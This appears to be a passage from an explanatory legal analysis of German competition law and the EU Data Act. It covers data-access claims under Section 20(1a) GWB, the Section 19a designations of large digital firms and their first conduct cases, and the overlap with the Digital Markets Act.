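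Parliament followed the study on firms that are not dominant, and went further. Under Section 20(1a), a firm can be dependent on another because its own activities require data that the other controls. Refusing to give access in return for adequate payment can be unfair even if nobody has traded such data before. The section does not require a value creation network, automatic generation or exclusive control. It could therefore help a firm like PeopleBrowsr, an American analytics company that built its business on Twitter's full stream of posts and went to court in 2012 to keep its access. It could also apply to the €10 million road survey, for which the study's main argument does not hold.

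The enacted rule is narrower because it refers to payment, which the ministry's draft of the section did not mention. Since the rule only describes a form of dependence under Section 20(1), a large claimant probably also has to show the clear imbalance of power that parliament added there. This requirement would matter to a national repair chain but hardly to a single garage.

Parliament also expanded the general list of factors for assessing dominance in Section 18(3) to include access to data relevant for competition (Universität Jena 2021). Until then, the act had mentioned such access only for multi-sided markets and networks. Schweitzer et al. had considered this change unnecessary too.

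The law firm Gleiss Lutz expected the amendment to make it significantly easier to claim data from dominant companies and from companies on which others depend. That seems right for the second group, because parliament removed an obstacle to those claims. But few published decisions have tested the new wording. In June 2023 the Bundeskartellamt ordered Deutsche Bahn to give travel apps live data on delays, cancellations and platform changes, which the railway used in its own app. Deutsche Bahn was dominant, however, so the case is of little help in predicting whether a garage could get data from a carmaker with 15% of the market.

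Kerber foresaw part of the problem in *Data Sharing in IoT Ecosystems and Competition Law* (2019), an article on connected cars. He argued that the rules on dominance and relative market power could solve some access problems if courts applied them suitably, but probably not most, and that rights to data or regulation of particular industries might also be needed. Under the competition rules, the garage would have to prove that it was dependent and that the refusal was unfair, then argue about price and format, to win brake jobs worth only €300 each.

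### The EU Data Act

The EU later created such a right in the Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025. Businesses and consumers who own, rent or lease a connected product are entitled to the data that the product generates and the manufacturer can readily obtain. They can also tell the manufacturer to pass the data to a third party of their choice. For products that come onto the market after 12 September 2026, manufacturers must make the data directly accessible to the user where this is relevant and technically feasible.

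In the example, the driver can now instruct the carmaker to send the brake readings to the independent garage, continuously and in real time where feasible. Nobody has to show that the carmaker is powerful or that the garage depends on it. The driver pays nothing. The carmaker may charge the garage reasonable compensation, but may charge only the cost of providing the data if the garage is a small or medium-sized firm without larger affiliates. The farmer now has a right to the harvest records and is also protected by a new ban on businesses imposing unfair data terms on other businesses.

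The Act makes a distinction much like the study's between by-products and special investment. It covers raw readings and data the manufacturer has prepared for use, but not conclusions the manufacturer has derived from them through further investment. For example, the garage can get the thickness of the brake pads but not the carmaker's forecast of when they will fail. Recipients may not use the data to develop a competing connected product, but they may offer competing repairs. The manufacturer can insist on measures to protect trade secrets and, in exceptional cases, refuse to share them.

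Kerber argued in *Governance of IoT Data* (2023) that the Commission's proposal for the Act would in practice strengthen manufacturers' hold over the data, and that users' right to share it was too weak to bring about much new competition. The final Act kept the feature most open to this criticism, since a garage still gets no data until a driver asks for it to be shared. A driver who is content with the carmaker's app has little reason to ask. A garage that wants to build its own forecast of brake wear would have to persuade thousands of drivers to share their readings. Section 20(1a) may still be a better way to get data on that scale, but a court would have to decide how much of a carmaker's fleet data one garage needs.

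## Did the study lead to Section 19a?

Parliament added Section 19a to the GWB in 2021. The section lets the Bundeskartellamt designate firms of "paramount significance for competition across markets" and ban them from certain practices. The study did not propose this category, though parts of the section resemble its ideas. Under the heading of conglomerate power, the study examined how a company can use data from one market to gain an advantage in another. For example, a company that knows what people search for can sell better advertising on its maps than a rival that has only maps. The study recommended no new rule for such advantages.

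### How strength in one market might carry over to another

Haucap and colleagues expected large digital firms to enjoy new economies of scope, which arise when one firm can do two things better or more cheaply than two separate firms could. Suppose that search data earn a company €2 a year per user and location data from a map service earn €1, but the two together earn €4 because advertisers then know both what people want and where they are. A search company that adds a map earns an extra €2 per user, twice what a company with only a map earns, so it can spend twice as much on a map service that it gives away.

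Complementary products can have a similar effect. Someone whose phone, watch and payment service work well together has a reason to buy headphones from the same company, and an entrant may have to match several products at once. Cloud computing and skills in artificial intelligence are useful in almost any market. A firm that has developed them for one business can use them to enter another, and may even sell them to its competitors there. The authors thought this might create gatekeepers across many markets, with a head start in disruptive innovation.

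But the same resources also let the large digital firms challenge each other. Microsoft's search engine competes with Google's, and Amazon competes with Google and Meta for advertising. Few start-ups could afford to compete on that scale. A rule that kept conglomerates out of new markets could protect the firm already there, which is often another conglomerate.

The study found no robust economic theory of power that goes beyond particular markets. The map example suggests why one is hard to develop. The extra €1 that the search company earns from the map is a real gain from combining the data, but it also makes competing harder for the independent map company. An authority can't tell from the size of the advantage alone whether competition will suffer.

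The authors therefore relied mainly on existing law. If a firm dominates at least one market, the ban on abuse already covers attempts to use that position to shut out competitors elsewhere. A firm with 30% of each of five markets is harder to deal with, because it may not dominate any of them. Section 20 could protect companies that depend on such a firm, and small or medium-sized competitors if the firm has superior market power. A large competitor that does no business with the firm would probably have neither protection.

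Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2018) took the study to mean that the rules on dominance needed no amendment for conglomerate strategies. In their 2019 English summary, the authors are less certain. They write that Section 20 "might help" and that many open questions remain about the economic power of digital conglomerates. They still recommended no new rule, but their doubts make parliament's later decision to write one less surprising.

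### Platforms that favour their own services

A marketplace that also sells its own goods can list them first, and, as with search engines, users may not notice the bias. But a platform may also promote its own service because it is better or saves users a step, as when a search engine shows a map among its results. The study proposed no new rule on self-preferencing. According to Kluwer Competition Law Blog, it concluded that existing law could generally deal with such strategies when they were not competition on the merits, and it pointed to the European Commission's Google cases. In one of these, the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for giving its own shopping comparison service better placement than its rivals'. The Court of Justice upheld the decision in September 2024, confirming that the law covered this conduct. However, the Commission had opened its investigation in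 November 2010, and the ministry had asked for the study to consider whether authorities could act early enough.

### Buying future competitors

The study proposed adding a sentence to Section 36(1) GWB, the main test in merger control, to address dominant firms that systematically buy start-ups. The Bundeskartellamt could then take into account a dominant firm's overall strategy of buying fast-growing companies with recognisable and considerable potential to compete with it. The start-up might be in a different market, as long as it addressed the same basic need. Each purchase may look harmless on its own, because the start-up is small and serves a niche. But if a dominant firm buys ten start-ups, each with an independent 10% chance of becoming a serious competitor, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them would have become one. The study did not propose stopping all such purchases,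 and described many of them as a legitimate part of competition.

Parliament did not add the sentence. Instead, the 10th amendment let the Bundeskartellamt require particular companies, after an inquiry into their sector, to notify it of acquisitions below the usual turnover thresholds. SZA's *Client Briefing Antitrust January 2026* (2026) reports the first order of this kind and calls the provision the "Remondis clause", after a German waste company. The power helps the authority find out about small deals, while the study's proposal was about what it may consider once it knows about them. The amendment also raised the general turnover thresholds, so the authority reviews fewer mergers overall.

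### What Section 19a allows

The Bundeskartellamt proceeds in two steps, which it may combine. It first decides whether a firm that is active to a significant extent on multi-sided markets or networks has paramount significance for competition across markets. Deceptive Design's *Abusive Conduct of Undertakings of Paramount Significance for Competition Across Markets*, which gives the section in English, lists five criteria: dominance on one or more markets, financial strength and other resources, vertical integration and activity on related markets, access to data relevant for competition, and importance for other firms' access to customers and suppliers. No single criterion is essential, so the authority could designate the firm with 30% of five markets. A designation lasts five years from the date it becomes final.

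Designation alone forbids nothing. The second step is an order against one or more of the practices on the statutory list, which include:

- favouring the firm's own offers in rankings, or pre-installing only its own apps on devices
- obstructing other firms' business where they need the designated firm to reach customers or suppliers, for example by stopping them from advertising elsewhere
- tying one service to another in order to expand quickly in a market that the firm does not yet dominate
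- making users accept the combination of their data from different services without a sufficient choice
- making it harder to move data to another service or to use different services together
- telling business customers too little about how well the service they pay for performs
- demanding data or rights out of proportion to the service, such as more than the firm needs to display an offer

The firm can still show that its conduct is objectively justified, but it carries the burden of proof, so it loses if the evidence is inconclusive, for example on whether a pre-installed app makes phones safer. Appeals go directly to the Federal Court of Justice, while other challenges to the Bundeskartellamt's decisions begin at the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf. Parliament added this rule late in the legislative process. It saves a round of litigation but leaves no second court to correct factual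 mistakes.

### Where the provision came from

Bundestag papers cite the study as a starting point for the 10th amendment as a whole, but this doesn't show where any particular section came from. The ministry's draft already contained Section 19a when it became public in October 2019. In their summary that December, Haucap and colleagues listed easier access to data, protection of multi-homing and the concept of intermediation power as suggestions of theirs that appeared in the draft, but did not mention Section 19a. Although the list was only a selection, they would probably have included the most conspicuous provision in the draft if they had regarded it as their own. The digital industry association Bitkom also remarked that the draft went beyond the study.

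The report of the Commission "Competition Law 4.0", *Ein neuer Wettbewerbsrahmen für die Digitalwirtschaft* (Schallbruch, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2019), came closer to Section 19a. It called for clear rules of conduct for dominant platforms, including a ban on favouring their own services without justification. About a year earlier, Schweitzer had co-written the 2018 study, which left self-preferencing to existing law. The two positions are compatible, since the Commission's ban would have covered only platforms that were already dominant. But the Commission wanted the EU to adopt the ban, whereas Section 19a is a national law and does not require dominance. Podszun told the Bundestag in 2020 that the section was a novel attempt to deal with digital platforms.

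Some parts of Section 19a resemble proposals in the study. The criterion on access to customers and suppliers is close to the wording the authors had suggested for judging intermediaries. This criterion probably owes something to them, since they counted intermediation power among the ideas the ministry had taken up. The ban on making it harder to move data resembles their proposed ban on obstructing switching, and both leave room for justification. These similarities are weaker signs of influence, because many expert reports at the time discussed the same practices. The criterion on data cannot be traced to the study, because the GWB had contained a similar one for platforms since 2017.

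The study and Section 19a differ most in how they deal with uncertainty about conglomerate power. The authors saw no robust theory of such power and preferred to look for abuse in particular markets or dependence between particular firms. Parliament made broad power across markets the reason for putting a firm under special supervision, and left for later which conduct to forbid. Competitors cannot go to court over a practice listed in Section 19a until the authority has issued an order against it. The study's tipping rule, by contrast, would have applied directly to a platform's conduct, as the enacted version of that rule did to ImmoScout24's discount.

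### Five designations and the first conduct cases

The Bundeskartellamt designated Google's parent Alphabet in December 2021, Meta in May 2022, Amazon in July 2022, Apple in April 2023 and Microsoft in September 2024. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025*, the designations are mostly complete and the focus has moved to particular practices. Alphabet did not appeal, so its first five-year term ends in early 2027.

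Amazon and Apple both appealed and lost. In its Amazon ruling of 23 April 2024, the Federal Court of Justice held that the authority does not have to prove a concrete danger to competition. It is enough that a firm has the strategic and competitive potential to affect competition across markets, so the court did not need the theory that the authors had found missing. The court rejected Apple's appeal on 18 March 2025, less than two years after the designation.

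The authority has mostly negotiated changes in conduct. Meta agreed in 2022 to let people use its virtual-reality headsets without a Facebook account. In October 2023 Google promised users more choice over whether it combines their data across services. Combining data in this way is very close to the data problem the study had discussed under conglomerate power. In April 2025 Google agreed to separate some of the services it had offered carmakers only as a bundle, and to let customers combine its maps with those of other providers.

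A harder case ended in February 2026, when the Bundeskartellamt prohibited Amazon from controlling the prices of independent sellers on its German marketplace, except in narrow cases such as excessive prices. Amazon had been hiding offers it considered too expensive, or removing them from the prominent box where most customers buy. The authority objected that Amazon competes with these sellers and could influence prices well beyond its own. It also ordered Amazon to pay about €59 million in economic benefits gained from the practice. Amazon replied that it would now have to promote uncompetitive offers.

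Stöhr (2024), in *Section 19a GWB as a measure of counter-power*, found the early practice promising because firms had changed their behaviour quickly, but saw a possible weakness in the lack of sanctions when a firm offers no commitments. The Amazon case partly answers this concern, though the authority also relied on the ordinary bans on abuse of dominance in German and EU law. Even with the new provision, the authority took more than three years to reach a decision after extending its investigation to Section 19a in November 2022.

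According to the Bundeskartellamt, Google, Meta and Amazon each dominated at least one market, so existing law, as the study interpreted it, could already reach them. In these cases Section 19a has helped mainly by shifting the burden of justification, shortening appeals and giving the authority a list of practices to work from. The study had also identified a possible gap in the law for firms that are strong in many markets but dominant in none, but such firms have hardly featured in the cases so far.

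### Legal uncertainty and the Digital Markets Act

Critics of Section 19a object that a firm cannot know in advance whether it has "paramount significance". The statute sets no threshold for turnover or number of users, and the Amazon ruling means that a firm cannot escape designation by showing that it has done no harm. The objection is reasonable for companies slightly smaller than the five now designated. The uncertainty has limited practical effect, though, because a firm cannot violate Section 19a until it has received an order prohibiting specific conduct.

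The overlap with EU law is a more serious problem. The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes a fixed set of duties on large "gatekeepers". It presumes that a firm is a gatekeeper if, among other things, one of its core platform services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. All five firms designated in Germany are also gatekeepers. They may therefore have to answer to two authorities for similar conduct, and a product change that satisfies one may not satisfy the other.

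The EU act generally stops member states from imposing their own obligations on gatekeepers for the purpose of keeping digital markets fair and open, but it allows national competition rules that impose further obligations on them. The Bundeskartellamt has applied such rules to services outside the EU regime. Google's 2023 commitments, for instance, covered more than 25 services that were not subject to the EU rules on combining data, including Gmail and Google News.

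Achim Wambach, an economist who had co-chaired the Commission "Competition Law 4.0", presented the Monopolies Commission's view to the Bundestag in 2020. The Monopolies Commission welcomed the special German rules as a way to gain experience, but thought uniform European rules should eventually replace them. The EU now has such rules, but they apply only to the services for which the European Commission has designated each gatekeeper. The Bundeskartellamt can act against a listed practice in any of a designated firm's services, including new ones, so giving up Section 19a now would leave some conduct to the slower law on dominance.
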